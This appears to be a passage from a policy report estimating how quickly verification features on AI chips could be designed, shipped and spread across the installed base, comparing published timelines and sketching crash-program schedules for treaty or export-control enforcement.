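Growth could well slow down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue. If installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of it. If sales then stayed at that level, the share of capacity with the feature would be 38 percent after one year and 55 percent after two, and would take 15 years to reach 90 percent if no chips were retired. This case is pessimistic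 because chips would probably keep getting more powerful for the same money.

Retiring old chips matters much less when computing capacity grows fast. If capacity doubles every nine months (D = 9), 84 percent of it carries the feature after 24 months, or 87 percent if owners have replaced a fifth of the old chips by then.

New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million NVIDIA H100s. Only about 16 million H100s' worth would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The share of working chips with the feature therefore reaches each level in the table three to six months later.

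In the Feynman example, where the feature first ships in August 2028, half of NVIDIA's installed capacity would have it by about May 2029 and 90 percent by February 2031, not counting installation time. Both dates assume that from the day the feature ships, NVIDIA sells only chips that have it.

### NVIDIA's installed base by generation

Old and new chip generations sell side by side for a while. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each generation's share of NVIDIA's installed computing power, leaving out the oldest chips. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation and the H100 to Hopper.

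| Generation | Late 2020 | Late 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 74% | 33% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Ampere | 24% | 66% | 87% | 62% | 21% |
| Hopper | – | – | – | 33% | 77% |

Hopper had started shipping by October 2022 and passed half of the total computing capacity in the spring of 2024, about 18 months later. The model with D = 10 predicts 10 months. NVIDIA was still selling A100s through most of 2023, which explains at least part of the difference.

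Blackwell spread faster, making up about 56 percent of all the computing power NVIDIA had sold since 2022 by October 2025, roughly a year after the first sales, according to Epoch AI's later estimates. The total more than tripled during that year, so Blackwell would have reached about 70 percent if it had accounted for all of the year's sales. But NVIDIA also sold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips. A government that wants the feature to spread quickly should therefore ask when the chipmaker will stop selling the old product, as well as when it will start selling the new one.

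Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's data to estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. In the model with D = 10, the new chips make up 89 to 96 percent of the fleet by then. Reaching the same shares would take 2.4 to 3.5 years with D = 9 and 4.9 to 7 years with D = 18. Petrie and Aarne expect a longer wait if growth slows, which they think could happen after 2030 because AI would by then need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

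### How long old GPUs stay in service

By that estimate, Ampere should have stopped mattering at the frontier by about September 2026, but the chips are still in service. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s from 2020 under contracts that run into 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). One of CoreWeave's founders said that its prices for Ampere chips rose during 2025 (PC Gamer). When SemiAnalysis looked for H100s and H200s to rent in 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out (*The Great GPU Shortage*).

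Even older chips stayed in service until recently. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100, a Volta chip, after eight. Neither retirement was due to the chips failing. At one American research center, technicians replaced only 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year, although the H100 rate is based on less than five months of data.

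Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued instead that electricity would push old chips out sooner, because once Blackwell was available in quantity, a data center with limited power could not justify running H100s at any rental price. The argument makes sense, since a newer chip does more work with the same power, but the shortage of 2026 kept demand for H100s high. If the shortage ends, owners may retire them faster. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical life of three to six years, which seems a little short compared with the records of the big cloud companies.

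A reasonable estimate is that old chips will be a small part of total computing capacity in 2.7 to 3.9 years, though many will probably run for twice that long.

### What the percentage hides

Ampere's share of NVIDIA's computing power fell from 87 to 21 percent between late 2022 and late 2024. Total Ampere computing power rose by about 11 percent over the same period, so the share fell only because NVIDIA sold so many Hopper chips.

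This matters for a treaty because a violator needs a certain amount of computing, whatever percentage of the world's total that happens to be. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then reach the limit in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

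In September 2024, the largest AI data center in the world had about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, that many H100s amounted to 0.5 percent of all the capacity sold.

The leftover capacity will be much larger if the feature arrives in August 2028. If installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year until then, it will reach about 230 million H100-equivalents, none with the feature. Even after 90 percent of the fleet carries the feature, those older chips will still exist unless their owners retire them. One percent of them would provide 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

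Better algorithms make the leftover chips more useful. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need 25,000 in two years. Better software also speeds up the chips themselves. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who said software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

How worrying this is depends on the treaty's purpose. If each state mainly fears falling behind, the percentage is a decent guide, because a rival with 2 percent of the world's computing power can't easily outpace everyone else. If the states want to stop anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model, the absolute amount matters more. The violator would still have to gather the chips and power them. Chips account for about half of a data center's electricity use, so 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each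 would need a site of roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

### Chips from other makers

The model also assumes that every chipmaker adds the feature. If only some do, and their chips make up a fraction m of new capacity,

fleet share = m × (1 − 2^(−t/D))

Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA had a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon had much of the rest. If only NVIDIA added the feature and it kept 60 percent of new sales, the share of the fleet with the feature would reach about 51 percent after two years with D = 9, and would never pass 60 percent. Google could supply much of the remainder if its chips also had the feature. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

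China's own accelerators add little to the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sales estimates for Huawei add up to about 700,000 for 2024 and 2025, or 3.5 percent of that total, though it warns that its error ranges for Huawei are rough. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a large Huawei-based site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

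A US export-control agency has no reason to track Huawei's chips, but they would matter to a treaty because they amount to 700,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the cluster in the example above. A treaty that relied on a feature in American chips would leave all of Huawei's chips unmonitored, so Huawei would have to add a compatible feature on its own schedule, or inspectors would have to monitor its chips from outside.

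### Buying before the deadline

Buyers who dislike the feature can order early. If they bring forward three months of purchases, the stock of chips without the feature grows by the equivalent of three extra months, and each share in the first table is reached three months later. With D = 9, the stock of old chips also ends up 26 percent larger.

The closest precedents are the chips that NVIDIA made for China. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H20 rose every quarter from 139,000 in early 2024 to 362,000 in early 2025, then fell to 153,000 in the quarter when the US government blocked them. Stockpiling may explain some of the rise, but ordinary growth in demand could have produced the same pattern.

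Factory output limits how many chips the world as a whole can stockpile. A single government or company can still build a stockpile by outbidding others for chips that would have been sold anyway, and a violator needs only a small part of a quarter's output. Short notice gives buyers less time to stockpile, but chipmakers need long notice to build the feature.

### When retrofits or registers have to cover the rest

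An export-control agency can accept a gradual rise in the share of computing capacity that carries the feature, because smugglers will probably lose interest in the old chips without it as better ones come out.

Waiting in this way won't work for a treaty that limits the absolute size of training runs, because one violator must not be able to gather enough unmonitored capacity for a forbidden run. With hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents left over, a violator could do that for years, so other measures would have to cover the old chips from the day the treaty took effect.

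Retrofits should start with the newest chips, because with D = 9, chips sold in the two years before the feature arrives make up 84 percent of the old capacity. In the 2028 example, retrofitting all of them would leave about 36 million H100-equivalents without the feature, on chips that were at least two years old when it arrived. Fitting modules to these older chips would take many more crews for much less computing power, so a chip register may be better for them.

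A register lists every chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors check a sample of the entries. This is practical for most of the world's AI computing power because a few companies own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to many smaller owners, whose chips are more likely to be missing from the register.

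The register would also need to record who uses the chips, because users don't always own them. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents its computing power under long contracts (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Public information can provide only a partial check. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reconstructed Meta's fleet from public data but had to rely on a spreadsheet of assumptions.

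An owner could also report chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site, so inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or keep them on the register. Resale may be easier to track. Princeton CITP points out that used H100s need power, cooling, networking and expertise, so most potential buyers already run data centers. If owners keep chips for up to nine years, a register of chips sold before August 2026 would have to last until 2035.

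## Published estimates for a normal schedule

In the Feynman example, a small digital feature whose specification arrives just before the design freeze reaches customers after 20 months. It takes another 30 months to reach 90 percent of NVIDIA's installed capacity, for a total of a little over four years, or five if the specification arrives just after the freeze. Published estimates for verification features range from less than one year to twelve years. These estimates often measure different things, so the ranges are hard to compare without knowing when each one starts and stops.

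### The CNAS estimate

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimates that building a hardened security module into every high-performance data-center chip would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years of work. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and that any required license was current. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip.

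CNAS says that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips with many of the necessary functions, and expects "moderate development effort" to close the remaining gaps. The hard part is protecting the module from someone with physical access to the chip, so the 18 months to 4 years is mainly for developing tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. The estimate is a poor guide to the time needed for a plain location reply, which could be ready sooner.

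CNAS considers owners who make little effort to cheat, owners who cheat in secret and owners who attack the chip openly. It suggests starting with firmware licenses on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Tamper-evident chips would come next and could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would move toward full tamper-proofing. The low end of the range probably fits tamper evidence better than tamper-proofing, but CNAS's summary gives one range for both.

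It is also unclear what would be finished after 18 months. If it is a security design that still has to be built into an accelerator, customers would wait more than three years, because going from specification to first shipments takes another 20 months. If it is a chip on sale, 18 months is less time than NVIDIA would need to add a simple counter in the Feynman example.

### Petrie and Aarne's two ranges

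Petrie and Aarne are clearer about both ends. They start when the accelerator's manufacturer begins active work and allow 1 to 4 years to change all leading accelerator designs. They then add the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips remain useful for frontier AI development, which gives

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the low end

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the high end

Most of the uncertainty is in the design time, which accounts for three of the 4.2 years between the two totals and has the weakest evidence. Petrie and Aarne call it a rough estimate. They say in a footnote that NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, but that "some sources", which they don't name, give three years from design to rollout for a major architectural change. Three years falls within their range but doesn't account for its limits of one and four years.

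Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, wanted the hardware to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. A manufacturer that started at once and needed three years would have missed that date by several months, which helps explain why Petrie and Aarne put so much work into retrofits.

### A shorter estimate from MIRI

Scher and Thiergart give shorter times in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). They expect adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers to take 1 to 3 years. They expect new chips with stronger security to take 2 to 5 years, including the time for those chips to saturate the world's stock.

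That is surprisingly quick, given that they also assume well-funded governments will try to defeat the hardware. But they assume substantial political will too, meaning committed support from decision-makers, so their range falls between a normal schedule and a crash program. They base their timelines on published work and discussions with experts.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about a chip that can run AI models but can't practically train them, which would let a treaty ban large training runs without banning the use of AI. They expect developing and testing it to take at least two years, and probably longer, not counting mass production. They also warn that it might be effectively impossible, since new training methods could use whatever operations the chip still performs.

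### One estimate in several places

Ansari gives 18 months to 4 years for research and development, followed by 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment. Both figures come from the CNAS report, so they are not an independent estimate.

The range has also come to cover more kinds of work. CNAS's summary applies it mainly to protecting a security module against tampering. Ansari applies it to on-chip work counters, hardware enforcement and cryptographic proofs of training. In such a proof, a developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors later repeat some of the training steps between snapshots to check that the results match. Researchers still have to find a secure and efficient way to do this at scale, and there is no particular reason to expect that to take as long as developing a tamper-proof package.

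Ansari uses the range to argue that work should start soon. Governments can require features in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips, and Ansari thinks this period may last about as long as developing and deploying the features would take. But its length is very uncertain. One assessment that Ansari cites puts Chinese self-sufficiency in advanced chips "years if not decades away". Starting early is sensible however long the period lasts, but whether there is enough time can't be judged from these figures.

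*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, interprets the CNAS report differently. It takes 4 to 8 years for fully tamper-proof hardware from a table in the report, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips in major data centers. The total is 6 to 12 years from early 2026.

The range of 4 to 8 years is hard to reconcile with the summary's figure of up to 4. The longer range may already include the four years of deployment that Ansari mentions, since 4 + 4 = 8. If so, the newsletter's total includes the replacement of old chips twice and should be 3 to 7 years.

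Even the separate estimates come from a small group of people. Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the 2025 estimate with Petrie, so the close match between their highest totals, 8 and 7.9 years, adds little confidence in either.

Chip engineers could provide an independent check, but they mostly publish figures for whole chips. *Design Conductor* gives a range of 18 to 36 months for a new leading-edge chip. It explains that a commercial design has to meet limits on speed, power and area together. Engineers usually need several rounds of changes to achieve this, and these add many months. A verification feature has to fit within the same limits.

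### The estimates side by side

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the first version of Petrie's licensing proposal, has the shortest estimate in the table because the proposal needs no new hardware.

| Source | Feature | Adversary | Start | End | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | License check in firmware | Smugglers | Work on the firmware | Existing chips can use licenses | Up to 1 | Own design, if chips have common security features |
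| CNAS | Hardened security module | From mostly honest owners to open attackers | Serious work by leading firms | Adequate protection against tampering | 1.5–4 | Own estimate |
| Ansari | Work counters, proofs of training, enforcement | Up to governments | Start of research and development | Sufficiently widespread deployment | 5.5–8 | CNAS |
| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee processor in the chip or on its board | Mainly governments | Manufacturer starts work | All leading designs changed | 1–4 | Rough estimate, unnamed sources |
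| Petrie and Aarne | The same | The same | The same | Old chips no longer useful at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 | The row above and Epoch AI's data |
| Scher and Thiergart | Processor and enclosure added to existing machines | Governments | Start of work, with political support | Retrofit available | 1–3 | Published work and experts |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | Governments | The same | New chips saturate the stock | 2–5 | Published work and experts |
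| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof hardware | Governments | Early 2026, with funding and chipmakers' help | Chips in major data centers replaced | 6–12 | CNAS, adjusted |

### How ready the technology is

Other researchers have assessed what is missing without estimating dates. Ansari draws on a 2024 RAND paper, which found that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND also describes a licensing scheme in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expires.

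O'Gara and colleagues list the open problems of each mechanism. One mechanism would limit how many accelerators can work together. A manufacturer could fix the members of each group in advance, or each chip could enforce a cap that a regulator can change. With fixed groups, somebody has to find a secure way to replace broken chips. An adjustable cap is difficult because network cards and switches detect only the devices directly connected to them and can't measure the size of the whole cluster.

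Chipmakers may build some of the hardware for such limits anyway. The H100 has circuits to encrypt data on its PCIe connection, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVIDIA would need similar circuits on NVLink to protect customers' data across several GPUs. A regulator could then limit a cluster through its encryption keys, as with interlocks. A feature that shares circuits with something customers already want doesn't have to compete for space on the chip, so it could ship one product generation sooner.

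Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Data-center inspections, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location tracking by software, chip registers |
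| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip work counters, license blocks, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | On-chip networking limits, training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some ratings may be out of date. NVIDIA's location tool is already in use, so at least basic location tracking now belongs in the top row. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also reports that developers demonstrated an early guarantee-processor prototype in November 2024.

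A feature with a low rating can still have a short schedule. Work counters are in the third row, but they need only ordinary logic and could go into the next chip that is still open to changes. The schedule for license blocks is less certain. Ansari thinks Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per block is too low once engineers add defenses against voltage attacks and against leaks through power use. Doubling the number would still take only 1 percent of an H100's transistors, so the extra area matters less than the time needed to design and test the defenses.

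### Comparison with real chips

For a logic-only feature, the published ranges fit the product timelines fairly well. OpenAI's Jalapeño went from initial design to tapeout in nine months, and Rubin went from tapeout to first shipments in ten. A chip that matched both would reach customers after 19 months. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one year is therefore too short for a new die, although it might be enough for a change to the circuit board, which they also count as built-in hardware.

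The upper estimate of four years is reasonable for the slowest of the leading companies. In the slowest Feynman case, the feature ships after 42 months, and a full respin would bring the total to 50 months, slightly more than four years. Two to four years is therefore a better range than one to four for getting a simple feature into every leading accelerator.

Estimates of how long the feature then takes to spread differ mostly because they use different endpoints and assume different growth rates. CNAS estimates four years until deployment is sufficiently widespread, while Petrie and Aarne estimate 2.7 to 3.9 years until old chips stop being useful at the frontier. If computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, 90 percent of it will have the feature after 2.5 years.

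Scher and Thiergart's lower figure of two years is too optimistic for a normal schedule. If shipments begin after 20 months, about 27 percent of capacity would have the feature four months later, at the two-year mark, assuming the same growth rate. Their upper figure of five years matches the Feynman example with a missed freeze.

The main disagreement is about physical security. OpenTitan's small chip took more than six years to reach a product. A determined chipmaker should be faster, but no comparable product shows that anyone can make a large accelerator tamper-proof in 18 months, or even four years. Eighteen months of development is more believable for tamper evidence, because the hardware only has to show damage that inspectors can find.

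These periods need not begin when an estimate is published. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that guarantee-processor projects received about $4 million in November 2024, but that none was active at the time of writing. That funding is less than half the smallest budget in Petrie and Aarne's roadmap. The newsletter also adds about a year for governments to draft policies before chipmakers begin, and a treaty specification could take much longer.

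O'Gara and colleagues warn that the pool of chips without the feature grows while development continues. If capacity doubles every nine months, finishing after four years instead of 18 months makes that pool about ten times as large (2^(30/9) ≈ 10).

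## What a crash program could and could not shorten

The normal-schedule estimates assume that chipmakers fit a verification feature around their other products. In a crash program, governments and chipmakers would put speed above cost and product plans, as the United States did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. That would save much of the time spent waiting for decisions, staff or a place in a factory's queue, but much less of the time that the physical processes take.

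### Estimates that assume urgency

The shortest timetable comes from *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay about how a US president might react to a sudden fear of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It allows two to four weeks for a first deal with AI companies and China. That deal gives the government about three months to develop verification tools for a lasting agreement in an all-out effort. The essay uses the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis as its model and rejects the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty because the treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

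The essay gives no date for new hardware. In the first weeks, officials would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors for verification because they wouldn't yet trust complicated new devices.

Researchers who do estimate hardware usually assume something milder than an emergency.

| Source | Urgency assumed | Result | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Most optimistic case | On-chip features developed and deployed | Months | Own judgment |
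| Harack and colleagues | Serious effort by states | Rules on data-center computing verifiable | A few years, at most five | Own analysis, with pessimistic assumptions |
| Scher and Thiergart | Substantial political will | Secure processor and enclosure on existing machines | 1–3 years | Published work and experts |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Ample funding and willing chipmakers | Tamper-evident retrofits in wide use, with inspections | 3–8 years | CNAS and Petrie and Aarne, adjusted |
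| Petrie and colleagues | Concerted research effort | Strong physical security and sophisticated checks | Several years | Own judgment |

CNAS says the work would most likely take years. Harack and colleagues chose five years as a horizon for comparing agreements, so the work could finish sooner. They judge that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One of their pessimistic assumptions is that developers can train a large model across many small sites almost as efficiently as at one big site, so inspectors would have to cover the small sites too. A program that only had to cover the largest data centers might need less time.

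None of these figures shows which steps a government could hurry, so it helps to take the stages one at a time.

### Decisions, product slots and people

The specification is the easiest stage to shorten if only one government needs the feature. Officials could bring together a dozen engineers from the chipmakers and security agencies, reuse an existing signature standard and settle the rest in about a month. They could also protect competing companies from antitrust suits over a shared design. Contracts needn't add much delay, since a government can promise to cover a company's costs and agree on the price later. These measures would help little if a rival state also had to approve the specification.

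A government could remove most of the wait for a product slot by ordering or paying NVIDIA to delay its current chip and add the feature to it, rather than saving the feature for the next one. Based on Vera Rubin's first quarter of volume shipments, compensation for a three-month delay might be around $20 billion, or about 0.4 percent of the $4.6 trillion in federal COVID relief that *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* uses for comparison.

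CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they build specified security features into their products. This incentive needs no public money and would probably appeal to chipmakers, but the government would give up some of its freedom to tighten export controls later.

Only a few companies would have to take part in a crash program. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts NVIDIA's share of the world's AI chips at about 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's share of computing power at a little over 60 percent, but even adding Google, Amazon and AMD would bring in only a handful of designers. The US government can give orders to NVIDIA, but it would need the agreement of TSMC or the Taiwanese government to move a chip to the front of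 TSMC's production queue.

People may be scarcer than money at first. The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* puts the number thinking seriously about monitoring and verification at under 100, and predicts that it would grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold in an emergency. But thousands of new engineers couldn't all be useful in the first month, because somebody would have to teach them a complicated and mostly secret chip design, and the people who know it best would already be busy trying to meet the schedule.

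AI agents, which already write and check circuits, have less of this problem. Petrie and colleagues propose having them write the methods for checking AI work, and using at least as much computing power on other AIs that look for mistakes in those methods. Human experts would still have to decide whether the rules the AIs had checked were the right ones.

A crash program could also pay two teams to design the same feature separately. If each design had a 60 percent chance of passing its first review, and the outcomes were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one passed. The real benefit would be smaller because both teams would work from the same specification, including any mistakes in it.

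Test equipment is comparatively easy to buy. The Institute for Progress says that access to advanced AI hardware is a major bottleneck for prototypes, since a rack can cost over $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. A government running a crash program could easily afford that, though it is a lot of money for a nonprofit.

Small teams are already building prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which runs on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, copies network traffic and repeats some of the calculations to check them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop with about 40 participants, says that small demonstrations can use off-the-shelf parts and still resemble what a treaty would need. Engineers have to choose between programmable network cards,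 which are easier to experiment with, and reprogrammable chips, which are more secure.

### Hot lots, reserved capacity and spare variants

Chip factories call a batch of wafers that jumps the queue a hot lot. In a busy factory, an ordinary wafer spends more than half its time waiting for machines. A hot lot skips most of the waiting but none of the processing. Factories seldom publish how much time this saves, but 0.7 to 0.9 days per mask layer is a reasonable assumption, compared with 1 to 1.5 days for an ordinary lot. With 80 layers,

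80 × 0.7 = 56 days, or 8 weeks

80 × 0.9 = 72 days, or about 10 weeks

The middle of that range is five weeks shorter than the normal 14.

A lot usually holds 25 wafers. At 60 Rubin-sized dies per wafer, with 60 percent of them working, one lot yields 900 working dies, enough for 450 GPUs. Two or three hot lots would therefore supply the engineers' first tests. Volume production of Rubin takes about 4,000 wafers a month, or 160 lots, which is too many for priority to speed them all up. Each hot lot also slows everything else in the factory, because machines have to stand idle until it arrives.

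In a crash program, the factory could instead start production wafers a few weeks after the sample wafers, without waiting for finished samples, and process them at normal speed. If the design didn't work, the program might have to throw away wafers worth $45 million, a small loss compared with a month's delay.

Reserving packaging lines and memory mostly prevents delays, because paying extra in the last month won't produce memory stacks that nobody ordered in advance. If a logic-only feature is added to a planned NVIDIA chip, the company will usually have reserved both already. If a government reassigns capacity from one accelerator to another, the first will be delayed instead.

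The chipmaker could also prepare two versions of the die, one with the feature and one without, at a cost of perhaps $30 million for the second mask set. If the new circuits caused a fault, the version without them could ship on time. A cheaper option is to put two versions of a small signing circuit on the same die and choose between them after testing. Both methods make it less likely that one mistake stops the whole product, but neither makes a wafer finish sooner.

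### What still takes time

Some tests become faster with more chips and others don't. Testing a license check for false stops would take 230,000 chip-days, which is 230 days with 1,000 chips or 23 days with 10,000. A 1,000-hour aging test takes six weeks with any number of chips. A crash program could ship chips before the aging test ended and replace any that failed later, but this would be a bad idea for a tamper sensor that destroys the accelerator.

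A full respin adds eight months to the normal schedule, but hot lots and priority at the mask shop could cut that to about five. Correcting the design and making new masks might take six weeks, and corrected samples could be out of the factory two months later. Engineers could test those samples while the ordinary production wafers were still being processed for another month and a half.

Adversarial review is hard to shorten by adding teams. Several teams can attack a feature at once, but when they find a flaw, engineers have to fix it before the teams can test the new version. Nine teams working for a month would also probably find many of the same easy flaws and miss some that one team would find in nine months.

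The Institute for Progress proposes a contest that would at least make good use of the time. Each team would get a cluster of less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Amodo describes a smaller effort of this kind at Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to break the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes.

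Unsolved research problems are the least predictable part of the schedule. Baker and colleagues, for example, want a way to compare a scanned chip layout with the code that describes its circuits, and a way to tell from a cluster's internal traffic whether it ran only the job its owner declared. More money lets more people work on these problems, but nobody can predict when they will succeed. A crash program should avoid depending on such results, even if that means accepting a simpler feature.

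### Three crash programs, month by month

The table below is this report's own calculation from these stages, not a published forecast. Each program starts once a government or a few close allies have ordered and funded the work. The first program adds a location reply or license check in firmware. The second is a retrofit using existing reprogrammable network cards and tamper-evident seals. The third adds a logic-only feature, such as a work counter, to a chip whose circuits engineers are still designing.

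| Stage, in months | Firmware only | Retrofit | Logic-only feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.5–2 | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| Programming, prototypes or circuit design | 2–5 | 6–18 | 2–5 |
| Layout and final checks | – | – | 3–6 |
| Masks, wafers and packaged samples | – | – | 3–5.5 |
| Testing and security review | 1–4 | 3–9 | 2–3 |
| Full respin | – | – | 0–8 |
| Volume production | – | 2–6 | 2–2.5 |
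| Installation | 1–6 | 3–9 | – |
| **Total** | **4.5–17** | **15–46** | **13–36** |

The low figures assume that nearly everything goes well, with hot lots for the samples and no respin. The high figures for the new chip assume ordinary factory speeds and one full respin. The new chip's security review runs alongside the design work, and the chip ships with the feature switched off if reviewers haven't finished.

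For comparison, the Spectre firmware took about nine months, well inside the range for firmware. Not counting the specification, a logic-only feature normally takes 20 months if the specification arrives just before the design freeze and 30 if it arrives just after. The fastest crash program takes 12 months after its one-month specification, so it saves eight months if the government meets the freeze and 18 if it just misses it.

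The totals for firmware and retrofits run until the features are in place at cooperating data centers, while the total for the new chip runs only until it begins to ship. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, chips with the feature will take another 30 months to make up 90 percent of it. A government with emergency powers could shorten that by ordering owners to switch off every accelerator without the feature. This would idle about 40 percent of computing capacity a year after first shipments, or 16 percent after two years.

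A different assumption matters most in each column. For firmware, the speed at which owners install the update accounts for five months of the 12.5-month range. A few cloud companies could install it in weeks, but smaller owners may stall. For the retrofit, development accounts for 12 months of the 31-month range, mostly because nobody has built a complete system. Installation could go quickly with enough people, but changing the network cards for a million accelerators in 14 weeks would take 500 crews. For the new chip, the respin accounts for eight months of the 23-month range.

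Bringing in a rival government would have a larger effect than any of these. If the United States and China took two years to agree on a specification, the totals would rise by 18 to 23.5 months, depending on the program and how long the specification would otherwise have taken. The fastest firmware program would then take 28 months instead of 4.5.

### Objections to hurrying

Rushed security often fails, as Intel's first Spectre microcode did. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get around both on-chip features and devices attached to the chip until research has made substantial progress.

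A hurried feature could still be used to collect evidence, as long as it had no power to stop chips automatically. Petrie and colleagues describe a makeshift early system that combines existing confidential computing, a custom network card for each server or small group of servers, locks, seals and cameras. If a sensor detected an intruder, the system would erase its memory and could also wipe the code it needs to start. A cheat who defeated one part could still be caught by the others.

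Chipmakers object instead that a company that has to delay its chip by a quarter can lose customers to competitors. An order that covers every American designer would reduce this problem, though a company about to tape out would suffer more than one that had just shipped. Huawei would gain whether one American company was delayed or all of them were. Chipmakers have a fair claim to compensation, and a government that refused it should expect them to look for reasons the feature can't be ready.

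Rival governments have the most serious objection. China would have good reason to suspect an American circuit that American engineers had designed secretly in a few months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides review the design documents and source code together, question every odd choice, and take sample components apart to check that they match the design. Meanwhile, they could start on a replacement that both sides had approved from the beginning. These steps are sensible, but they would add back much of the time that the crash program saved. They also require Chinese specialists, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found that essentially no community working on treaty verification existed in mainland China.

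A device that measures very little would be easier to accept. Fist's example is an X-ray scanner used at a Soviet missile factory under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It showed the diameter of each missile leaving by rail, which was enough to identify a banned type, without revealing the design details the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret. Similarly, a crude meter that both sides understand might suit a hurried AI treaty better than a processor that can check almost anything.

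How much doubt a government will tolerate is also a political question. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A frightened government might accept more doubt than those negotiators did, but it might also become more suspicious.

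The last objection is that AI may move too fast for any of this. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. A logic-only crash program that started in January 2027 would ship its first chips in February 2028 at the earliest. Even the fastest firmware program takes longer than the three months that the interim deal in *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* is supposed to provide. The essay's guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if the United States stopped. That would leave time for firmware, but few presidents would want to use up the whole lead waiting for it.

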